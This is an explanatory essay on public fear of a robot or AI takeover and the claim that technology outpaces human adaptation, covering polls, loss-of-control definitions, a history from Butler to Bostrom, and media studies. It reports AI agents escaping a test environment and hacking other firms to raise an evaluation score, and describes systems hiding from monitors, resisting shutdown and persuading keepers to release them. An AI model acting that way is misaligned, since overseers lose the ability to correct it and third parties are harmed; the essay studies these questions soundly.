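# Fear of a robot takeover and the claim that technology improves faster than people can adapt

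## The two claims and the evidence that bears on them

The fear of a robot takeover is the fear that machines will escape human control or replace it. In public debate, it often appears alongside the belief that technology now improves faster than people and institutions can adjust. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Meanwhile, on one benchmark of realistic household activities for robots, the best team completed only about one in eight, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

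These results can both be true because they measure different things. The pollsters asked about future AI systems, while the benchmark tested current robots. Software might become dangerous without ever learning to load a dishwasher, but the benchmark is much more relevant to a fear of robot soldiers. The 73% figure doesn't show which threat respondents had in mind.

### Chatbots, agents and robots

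A chatbot produces text or images for a person, so a wrong answer usually causes harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Both can run on the same language model, but an agent's output takes effect directly, such as by sending an email or running code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped guide, treats agents' mistakes as riskier because people may not get the chance to step in first. The distinction is blurry in actual products, because many chatbots can now call tools when a user asks.

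A robot is a machine with a body that senses and acts in the physical world, so software alone does not count. The important difference among robots is who or what decides their next movement. An engineer decides a scripted industrial robot's movements in advance. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A person decides a teleoperated robot's movements from a distance. An autonomous robot perceives its surroundings, decides and acts without human control. The large majority of industrial robots now in use are scripted or teleoperated, so we can learn very little from a count of factory robots about how many machines could operate autonomously.

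It is hard to tell from a video which kind of robot one is watching. Rivière and Denain mention a humanoid that appeared to water plants but apparently did not do so autonomously. In February 2026, humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed martial arts at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing, a performance that Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* describes as stunning. A rehearsed routine is good evidence of balance and timing but weak evidence of transfer, a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in a new place without retraining. Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck and advise readers to assume it is absent unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

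Some autonomous robots already work commercially, delivering food in several cities, moving goods around warehouses and inspecting underwater pipes. Moving around requires less precision than handling objects. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse owners can also arrange their buildings to suit robots, but few people will rearrange their kitchens for one.

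Robot makers are also starting to use language models in their machines. Figure has connected its humanoids to OpenAI's models to help the robots keep track of a task. Better software can therefore improve a robot's planning fairly quickly, but the robot still needs working hands to do the task.

### Four fears in one phrase

"Robot takeover" covers at least four worries, and each would need different things to be true.

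To overpower people by force, as they do in films, robots would have to work in places that nobody had arranged for them, against people trying to stop them. That requires transferring skills to new conditions far more than picking parcels off a shelf does. They would also have to keep going, but the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, and Stretch, a commercial robot that unloads boxes, needs an employee to bring it to the right spot. Anyone with the hardware can copy software, but robots are physical objects, as *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out, and somebody has to build each one. Finally, something would have to direct the robots against people, either software that no longer obeys its operators or a human commander, so the fear of robot force always includes a fear of one or the other.

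AI software escaping control is a separate matter and doesn't require a robot body. In a takeover, machines rather than people decide what happens to humanity, and people cannot reverse this. Loss of control means only that a system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. It might last only an afternoon and affect only one company.

Much of the literature uses "loss of control" for something nearer to a takeover. In the *International AI Safety Report*, regaining control has to be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires that there be no clear path back. Others set the bar much lower. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, cite a US Senate bill under which a system that behaves contrary to its instructions already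 counts. They propose three grades instead, according to how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop:

- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example.

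Without grades of this kind, they warn, people may raise false alarms over small events and then stop listening to warnings. But they leave human disempowerment off their chart because they consider it too uncertain to place, so the chart doesn't cover a takeover in which people survive but no longer decide anything.

The *International AI Safety Report* names three conditions for software to escape human control for good. The system must be able to undermine control, for instance by hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to rein it in. It must also have a tendency to use those abilities harmfully. Finally, people must have deployed it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do damage. An agent that can rent cloud computers, for example, has more opportunity to do so than a customer service chatbot. Using evidence published before December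 2025, the report judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough to meet the first condition. By August 2026, however, the Singapore Consensus was citing evidence of systems using limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios.

People could also lose control without any machine rebelling. In what researchers call passive loss of control, people delegate one decision after another, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. If people could never take those decisions back, this too would be a takeover, and tests for disobedient software could miss it entirely.

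*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) covers a March 2026 poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Machines could take jobs on a large scale while obeying every instruction. For that to happen, they would have to do most paid tasks more cheaply than people, employers would have to use them to replace workers instead of helping them, and demand for human work would have to grow too slowly to make up the loss. Economists disagree most about the last condition. The *International AI Safety Report* includes one estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are "exposed" to AI, but exposure only means that AI could perform or complement some of the tasks in them.

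Radiology is the usual example given for caution in predicting job losses from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of lecture slides by Narayanan, contrasts this with projections that the profession will grow for decades. One profession can't settle the question for all others, but this example shows that a forecast about a machine's skill can differ widely from a forecast about employment.

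The last fear is that people will use machines against other people. Its conditions are the easiest to meet, since it requires a person or government with a harmful purpose and a capable enough system that follows instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI in cyberattacks. It also documents scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, though it has little systematic data on how common they are. Military use belongs here too, though people disagree about which uses are harmful.

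When asked to choose, Americans worry more about people using AI with bad intentions than about machines acting alone, by 52% to 33% in Quinnipiac's September poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order. That ought to affect how readers interpret the 73%. It also complicates the remedies, because making AI follow its operators' instructions more faithfully would reduce the danger of software escaping control but would not stop an operator with bad intentions, and might give him a more dependable tool.

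### Three speeds

The pace claim is that technology improves faster than people and institutions can adapt to it. It involves three rates, and arguments about it go wrong when they treat evidence about one rate as evidence about another.

Capability is what systems can do, whether or not anybody uses them. Adoption is how widely people and firms use them. Adaptation means the changes people make in response, such as new skills and habits, reorganised firms, laws and safeguards. If every pupil in a school uses a chatbot but the teachers still set the same take-home essays and mark them the same way, the school has high adoption and little adaptation.

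The same rate of adoption can look fast or slow depending on the measure. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that this use takes up only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The technology therefore seems to be widespread, even though most work is still done without it. Adoption also varies by country. In the *International AI Safety Report*, it ranges from over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in many poorer countries.

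Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, divide the process more finely in a guide to their thesis, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish between what a model can do, the products that companies build on it, users' learning, and organisational and legal changes, which often require many people to act together. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can go. A model can pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Air traffic control is a slow case, since it still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of not modernising it are plain. Since benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of capability gains should worry us less than it does.

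That reasoning is persuasive for jobs, where an employer has to buy the system, trust it and rearrange the work around it. It is much less reassuring about misuse, because a fraudster doesn't have to wait for an industry to retrain, and a single early adopter can do a lot of harm while average adoption stays low. Software also doesn't need to be widely adopted before it can escape its operators' control, since that could happen inside the company that built it. The rate that matters therefore depends on the fear.

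The claim that technology improves faster than people can adapt compares capability with adaptation, but nobody has a common unit for the two. Researchers measure capability by test results or by the length of the tasks a system can finish. Adaptation takes the form of retrained workers, revised exams and new laws. If test scores rise while a law stays the same, that doesn't prove the law has fallen behind, because it may already cover what the new systems do. The speed of adaptation also varies, since a person can change a habit in a week while a parliament may need years to change a law.

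One reason to expect a lag is what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Lawmakers may lock in a useless or harmful rule by acting early, or leave people exposed by waiting for proof. This explains how adaptation could fall behind, but records are needed to show whether it has.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

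Surveys measure people's beliefs about danger rather than the danger itself. This is also true of surveys of experts, although experts may have better grounds for their beliefs. Experiments can also show what raises or lowers people's fear, but a film clip that frightens its viewers doesn't change how dangerous machines are.

Capability tests measure the machines more directly, but they have their own problems. Some contain invalid questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found them in widely used tests, from 2% of one mathematics set to 42% of another. Uncertainty about what a score means is harder to fix. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, check studies for three kinds of validity. Construct validity means that a test measures the intended property, so that apparent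 deception, for example, is not just memorised text. Content validity means that the test covers the whole of that property, and external validity means that the result would hold outside the laboratory.

None of the 19 studies examined scored high on external validity, and the overall case for loss of control was graded "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality of the evidence on systems available up to mid-2025, not the probability of losing control. There may be a limit to how good the evidence can get for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible researcher will release a system to see whether it takes over.

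Incident reports are more realistic than laboratory tests because they record failures in actual use, but they usually omit the total number of uses. Without that total, readers cannot tell whether a hundred reported failures occurred in a thousand uses or a billion. Adoption records count uses, or at least users, but they cover only systems that people already have and provide little evidence about the next one.

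| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Writings, films and news | How have people described a machine takeover, and since when? | Did audiences believe it, and is it likely? |
| Surveys | What do the public or experts believe and fear? | How dangerous are the machines? |
| Experiments on people | What raises or lowers fear? | Is the fear justified? |
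| Capability tests | What can a system do under set conditions? | What will it do elsewhere, and will anyone use it? |
| Incident reports | What has already gone wrong, and how? | How often does it go wrong? |
| Records of adoption, jobs and law | How far has use spread, and what have people changed in response? | Will those changes be enough for later systems? |

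## Writings, films and news: how a machine takeover has been described since 1863

### Butler's breeding machines and Čapek's rebels

Stories about artificial servants are far older than any machine that could do their work. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* starts with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus forges women out of gold to help him in his workshop. The idea that machines as a class might rule people is much newer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, described it in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper.

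In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published his theory of evolution, Samuel Butler applied it to machinery. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. Human use takes the place of natural selection, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. Watches, for example, might one day drive clocks to extinction. Butler was struck by how far machines had advanced, from the lever to the huge steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants progressed slowly. The idea of a machine takeover therefore included a version of the claim about technology's faster pace from the start, although Butler compared machines with living species rather than with laws or schools.

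In Butler's letter, people spend more and more of their lives feeding, repairing and building machines, until man is to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. No machine attacks anybody, and Butler even expects the machines to treat people kindly, since they cannot reproduce without human hands. This resembles passive loss of control, and it ends in a takeover, with the machines holding "the real supremacy".

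Butler ends his 1863 letter by demanding the destruction of every machine. He argues that if this is impossible, people are already in servitude to machines. The letter is playful, but people still make this argument seriously. Dependence alone does not amount to a takeover, however. Most of humanity would starve without farming, yet few people conclude that wheat controls them. A takeover also requires machines that make decisions, which the steam engines of 1863 did not do. Butler saw this gap and predicted that people would keep adding "self-regulating, self-acting power" until it did for machines what intellect does for humans.

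Descriptions of a machine takeover began to include killing with *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The play introduced the word "robot", which comes from a Czech word for forced labour. A factory makes its robots from artificial flesh rather than metal, and they can pass for human. In one scene, the factory's manager explains that a working machine must not play the piano or feel happy, just as a petrol engine must not have tassels. Governments then turn the robots into soldiers. One of the factory's scientists alters some of them to be more like people, and the robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder.

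The takeover in Čapek's play, unlike the one Butler described, requires a very large number of capable bodies and a humanlike wish to be master. But as in Butler's account, humans give away much of their power themselves. Before the revolt and massacre, they have already stopped working, stopped having children and handed over their weapons.

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, grew tired of plots in which the creature destroys its creator. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". He thought engineers would build safeguards into robots as they do into other tools. His Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them unless that would cause harm, and let it protect itself only when doing so doesn't conflict with the first two laws.

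Many of Isaac Asimov's plots are about how his Three Laws of Robotics go wrong. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an angry engineer tells a robot to go and lose itself, and it obeys by hiding among dozens of identical robots. "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), published before most people had seen a computer, describes a takeover by large stationary computers that manage the world's economy. They still obey their rules, but they quietly steer humanity for its own good, and nobody is in a position to overrule them.

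### Speed, purposes and self-improvement

A year later, the mathematician Alan Turing discussed the subject on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. In his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that machines able to learn from experience would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked his letter.

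Turing said little about how machines would take control from people. A chess program can outplay its owner without having any power over them. For a machine to take control, something has to connect its superior play to decisions that matter outside the game, and something has to stop people from intervening.

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that a machine can only give back what somebody has put into it, so that its owner can always step in. His counterexample was a program for playing draughts. The simplest kind scores each possible move with fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, then picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews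 its past games and calculates which weights would have fitted the wins best. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could outplay the person who had programmed it. That person had chosen the factors but could no longer foresee the strategy.

Speed makes the problem worse. Wiener thought people may well understand what a machine is doing, but only long after it has finished. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help an operator who doesn't know it is time to press it.

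Under those conditions, a small mistake in the instructions can be disastrous. Someone who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production months ago. A machine that has learned war from war games could win on points while sacrificing national survival, if the rules for winning leave out what the country actually wants. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

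Wiener's machines can do harm without bodies or resentment if they are connected to a factory or a missile and their operators react too slowly. But his examples fall short of a takeover. The bottle manufacturer loses his money but can still shut the factory, and the war machine might destroy humanity without governing anything afterwards. Wiener describes machines in charge only when he compares them to slaves. He suggests that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, because complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This comparison is weaker than the rest of his argument, because a slave has interests of his own before anyone gives him an order, and people disagree about whether an intelligent machine would have any. His argument about badly stated purposes applies whether or not the machine has interests of its own.

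Wiener's warning has also lasted. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes a striking overlap between some passages of the paper and that forum's discussions of AI risk. When the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended Russell's *Human Compatible*, the best-known recent book on the problem, he summed up its subject as machines that do what we ask but not what we really intend.

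I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, added a reason to expect the gap between people and machines to widen suddenly. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, in an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

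Good had been thinking about that condition for years. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that an explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) imagined the machines as oracles and preferred that there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He still opened the 1966 article by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

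Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and his definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee this. Better designs might need slow experiments, more chips or more electricity, in which case a machine could be cleverer than all its designers and still improve at an ordinary pace. Good's argument shows that an explosion is conceivable, but showing that it is likely would require measurements of how research speeds up.

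### From the singularity to "Pacing the Frontier"

Later authors renamed Good's explosion the "technological singularity", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explain in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, the mathematician and science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He also argued that locking such a system up would probably fail, and asked readers to imagine being prisoners who think a million times faster than their jailers. Over what felt to them like years, they could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. Vinge's argument relies on the same difference in speed as Wiener's, but in Vinge's version the machine persuades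 the slower people to do its physical work.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, returned to physical machines in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*. He grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-copying machine can multiply. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. The danger he described depends on machines physically reproducing, which Butler's machines could not do and today's robots still cannot.

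In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined Good's idea of rapid improvement with Wiener's concern about machines given a purpose that leaves something out. Bostrom's well-known example is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible. He added that a very capable system might seek resources and try to avoid being switched off whatever its final goal, because both would help it reach almost any goal. It might also behave well while it is weak, because misbehaving early would get it shut down. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* introduces Bostrom's work straight after Good's passage.

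This would explain why a machine might resist people without hating them or wanting power as humans do. It would also make good behaviour in tests less reassuring, which is a difficulty for the theory as well as for the testers. A safe system and a patient dangerous one would both obey, so obedience cannot show which kind a system is. Researchers have to look for evidence inside the system or in situations where it has no reason to pretend.

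In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, it could be signed both by people who feared software escaping human control and by people who feared terrorists with AI-designed viruses. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many prominent people took extinction seriously, but not that they agreed on how it would happen.

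In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, if that ever became necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced the text and counted 1,224 signatories a day after publication. The letter's premises are that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. This is the same explosion that Good described.

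A week before, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the incident as an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, which resembles Wiener's nominal victory on points. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said afterwards that companies might have to pace development to give society time to strengthen its defenses. By then, the fear of a takeover and the claim about pace had nearly become one argument, because the signatories feared software that improves faster than anybody can make it safe.

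| Text | How people lose power | What part bodies play |
|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | They devote their lives to tending machines | The machines are physical but harm nobody |
| Čapek, 1920 | Manufactured workers revolt and kill them | Essential |
| Turing, 1951 | Learning machines outthink them | None |
| Wiener, 1960 | A fast machine pursues a badly stated purpose | None, if the machine is connected to a factory or weapons |
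| Good, 1959–1966 | Machines design better machines and may not be docile | None |
| Vinge, 1993 | A faster mind persuades its keepers to release it | None |
| Joy, 2000 | Self-copying machines spread beyond control | Essential |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A capable system protects a goal that omits human welfare | None at first |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Automated research outruns safety measures | None |

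The rebellious robots come from a playwright, and the mathematicians who wrote about computers left them out from 1951 onwards. The texts therefore don't quite support the common account that experts first feared rebellious robots and later learned to fear software. Wiener's 1960 work is the turning point for concern about badly chosen goals. Joy is the exception in writing about robots, but he worried about them copying themselves, which software does far more easily.

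### Films, pictures and headlines

Some films presented the threat as a computer rather than a robot, and did so earlier than their reputation suggests. HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has no body apart from the spaceship it runs. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name traces the murders to conflicting orders, the kind of failure Norbert Wiener warned about. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet decides in a fraction of a second to exterminate humanity and starts a nuclear war. The metal skeletons come later, to hunt the survivors. The poster shows a man with a gun, although the story is about software that people have connected to weapons.

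Some of these machines are friendly. doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence in fiction* discusses the helpful R2-D2 of *Star Wars* and the lovable robot of *WALL-E* alongside HAL. It also reports that scientists often call such plots implausible but mention fictional robots in many AI research articles, mostly in a utopian context.

Pictures in AI news need to be considered separately from the text, because a robot can illustrate an article that has nothing to do with robots. Better Images of AI, a non-profit project, offers editors a free library of alternatives to the usual white humanoids and glowing brains, which it says mislead readers about what AI is. Its criticism may well be right about individual pictures, but it doesn't show how often editors use them, or whether they use them less now that AI companies and their executives are in the news every day. Fortune illustrated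 Nolan's report on the open letter with a photograph of Donald Trump, Altman and the head of Google DeepMind at a G7 meeting.

Words can change a story as much as pictures do. Nolan wrote that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools to slow development if it became necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opened by reporting that they had urged the government to slow the pace. Asking for the means to slow development is different from asking for a slowdown, although CNN did go on to quote the letter's own words about developing tools. Someone who saw only the headline would have thought the letter was more alarmed than it was.

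### Three decades of the New York Times

To find out which descriptions were common, researchers have counted them. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They searched for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and found more than 8,000. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and ticked any hopes and fears it contained from a fixed list. One of the fears was "loss of control", defined with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples.

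The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Total AI coverage also rose steeply from late 2009, so the number of such articles must have grown by much more. Even so, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. Negative views of AI's effect on work became more common, as did hopes for its use in medicine. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988 and then declined, apart from a recent uptick.

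The tripling is based on few cases. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than eight a year on average and under 3% of the paragraphs they had collected. Because the fears were rare, they counted a paragraph if at least one of its three readers marked it. They checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, and found that 81% of the paragraphs it counted were genuine cases. Requiring two readers to agree removed every false positive but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If the error rate was the same for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. The researchers re-examined only paragraphs that at least one reader had marked, so the check could not find cases that all three had missed.

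These errors alone would not produce a rising trend, unless readers became more likely to see Skynet in recent articles than in old ones. The category is a bigger problem here. It combines a permanent takeover with a worry about whether people can still supervise a computer system, and it doesn't separate robots from software. For example, Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 passage about computer scientists debating limits on research because people might lose control of systems that wage war or chat with customers on the phone, and the passage doesn't mention a robot uprising.

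Fast and Horvitz also looked at which subjects appeared alongside AI in each period. Space weapons were prominent in the late 1980s, chess in the late 1990s, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and driverless vehicles after 2010. "Doomsday" also appeared in that last period. For the years before 1986, they had only article abstracts, 247 that mentioned robots and 40 that mentioned AI. In the 1950s, "robot" often meant a guided missile, and in the 1960s and 1970s it often meant something that a rocket carried into space. The abstracts from the early 1980s include the first worry about jobs and the first report of a death, when a robot arm killed a factory worker.

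Fast and Horvitz also tested whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper. They trained a program on their *Times* paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of loss of control rose there too, which makes it less likely that the trend was limited to the *Times*. However, the program detects the fear most easily when people express it in words similar to the newspaper's.

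The study ended more than six years before the release of ChatGPT, and coverage has changed since. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviews more recent work, including a 2024 study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, which found that news outlets convey "AI anxiety" by depicting AI as an autonomous and opaque entity, independent of human control. That description doesn't include a robot body, so news coverage seems to have shifted from robots to software, as the experts had already done. In Wiener's examples, however, somebody chose the purpose and connected the machine. If journalists present AI as acting on its own, they leave out the company that trained it and the customer who gave it access, and readers have less reason to ask what those people should have done differently.

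### Sorting the stories, and asking people for theirs

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine intelligent machines, read their way through 300 works, non-fiction as well as fiction. They sorted what they found into four pairs, each made up of a hope and the fear that goes with it:

- The hope of living far longer comes with the fear of losing one's humanity.
- The hope of a life without work comes with the fear of becoming redundant.
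- The hope that machines will satisfy every desire comes with the fear that people will no longer need each other.
- The hope of power over others comes with the fear that the machines will turn against their owners.

Uprising is therefore one fear among four, and it grows out of a wish for better weapons. The scheme helps show what else the stories are about, but it depends on the judgment of the people who sorted them. It also doesn't measure how common each kind of story is, so one kind could fill a hundred times as many books as another. The works are English-language and Western, so the four pairs may not fit how people elsewhere imagine machines.

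Cave and Dihal then worked with Coughlan, of the BBC, to find out which of these stories the British public knew. For *Scary Robots*, they surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to match the population. They showed respondents one sentence for each hope and fear and asked whether they had come across the idea in the media or in conversation. Redundancy was the most familiar at 55%, followed by an easier life at 53% and uprising at 44%.

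The sentence for uprising was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which mentions neither robots nor a revolt. So the 44% measures familiarity with a rather general idea, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the share of British people who know the story of the robot rebellion.

Before seeing any of these sentences, 622 respondents described AI as they would to a friend. Of these, 42% mentioned computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, and 25% mentioned robots. The paper's summary describes this second group as a quarter who "thought it meant robots", which is a stronger claim, because a person can mention a robot as an example of AI without confusing the two.

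Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also used an open question in *From tools to thieves*, collecting more than 12,000 metaphors for AI over twelve months from a nationally representative American sample. The tools and thieves in the title are very different images, and neither is a conqueror. Asking people for metaphors has an advantage over showing them a list, because a list that includes an uprising reminds everyone of uprisings. The answers also come closer to what people have in mind than a count of newspaper paragraphs does, though they don't show where people got their images.

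### Does fiction cause the fear?

A common claim is that people fear a takeover because they have seen too many films. This is true only if people have encountered such stories, the stories have made them more afraid, and the same fear did not come from somewhere else. The counts above support only the first condition. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), a comparison of several countries, found that researchers knew relatively little about whether stories about AI influence what different publics think. A later section covers experiments, which can test the effect directly.

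In the British survey, only 14 of the 622 people who described AI mentioned fiction. They named only films and television series, most often *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, with six mentions. *The Terminator* had two. Cave and colleagues rightly call this too few to draw conclusions from. The question didn't ask people where their ideas came from, and a film could shape someone's picture of AI long after they had forgotten watching it.

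Across all eight ideas, how many people had heard of an idea had almost no correlation with how many were concerned about it, which suggests that hearing a story is not enough to create the fear. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer the company of machines, but 51% were concerned about it, the same share as for redundancy, the best-known idea. Twice as many people had heard of an uprising as had heard of the preference for machine company, but slightly fewer, 45%, were concerned about it.

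That counts against a simple version of the charge, though not decisively. There were only eight ideas, some attractive and some not, and the researchers admit that their sentences for redundancy and machine company overlapped. The comparison is also between ideas, not people, so those who watch the most science fiction may still be the most afraid of an uprising.

The timing of coverage in the *New York Times* also fits poorly with the charge that the fear comes from science fiction. The paper linked AI to science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, when *Terminator 2* was in cinemas, but loss of control became a frequent topic only years later. By then its articles were quoting computer scientists, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Mentions of AI's role in fiction also increased over the thirty years, but a reader who became worried in 2015 could have got the worry from the science pages.

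But the experts also read fiction. Turing referred his listeners to a novel, Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice and the three wishes of "The Monkey's Paw" to explain the literal-mindedness of machines, and Vinge wrote novels himself. Good remarked that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Fiction and expert writing influenced each other for a century, and counting texts cannot separate their effects.

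Fiction probably influences how people imagine a takeover more than whether they fear one. Very few people have met a humanoid robot, yet a quarter of British respondents mentioned robots when they explained AI. Cave and colleagues attribute this partly to films, which usually give AI a body, and partly to the real overlap between AI and robotics. They worry that the image draws attention to killer robots with guns and away from problems such as biased algorithms. It could also mislead people who fear a takeover, because seeing a robot fall over might reassure them about software.

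## The argument that technology outruns human adaptation, and the objections to it

### A fifty-year lag in the law

Samuel Butler compared the progress of machines with that of animals and plants, while the American sociologist William Ogburn compared it in 1922 with the progress of laws and customs. Later versions of the argument mostly follow Ogburn. He distinguished a society's material culture, such as houses, factories and tools, from its adaptive culture, the laws, customs and beliefs through which people adjust to those things. Inventions usually change the material culture first, and Ogburn called the delay before the adaptive culture catches up "cultural lag". During that delay, people live under rules made for conditions that no longer exist.

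He also tried to measure a lag in years, which few of his successors have done, using industrial accidents in the United States. When most work was done by hand, accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Factories and railways made accidents common, but the courts let employers argue that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that his own carelessness had contributed, or that a fellow worker was to blame. The states eventually passed workmen's compensation laws, which pay injured workers almost automatically. Five states had such laws in force by the start of 1912 and forty by 1920, so Ogburn put the end of the lag at about 1915.

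The start of the lag was harder to date, because nobody had counted the early accidents. Ogburn estimated from 1913 figures that about one industrial worker in a thousand died in an accident each year. He applied this rate to the 3.5 million men in industry, transport and trade in 1870, which gives 3,500 deaths in that year and about 300,000 over the next four decades. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, and that the law had lagged by about half a century.

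Even if work was only half as dangerous in 1870 as in 1913, that would still mean many deaths. But the date when a country "needed" a law is a judgement, and a factory owner might have chosen a later one. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how scholars received Ogburn's idea, reports that critics attacked the idea for this subjectivity. The idea stayed plausible anyway because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something.

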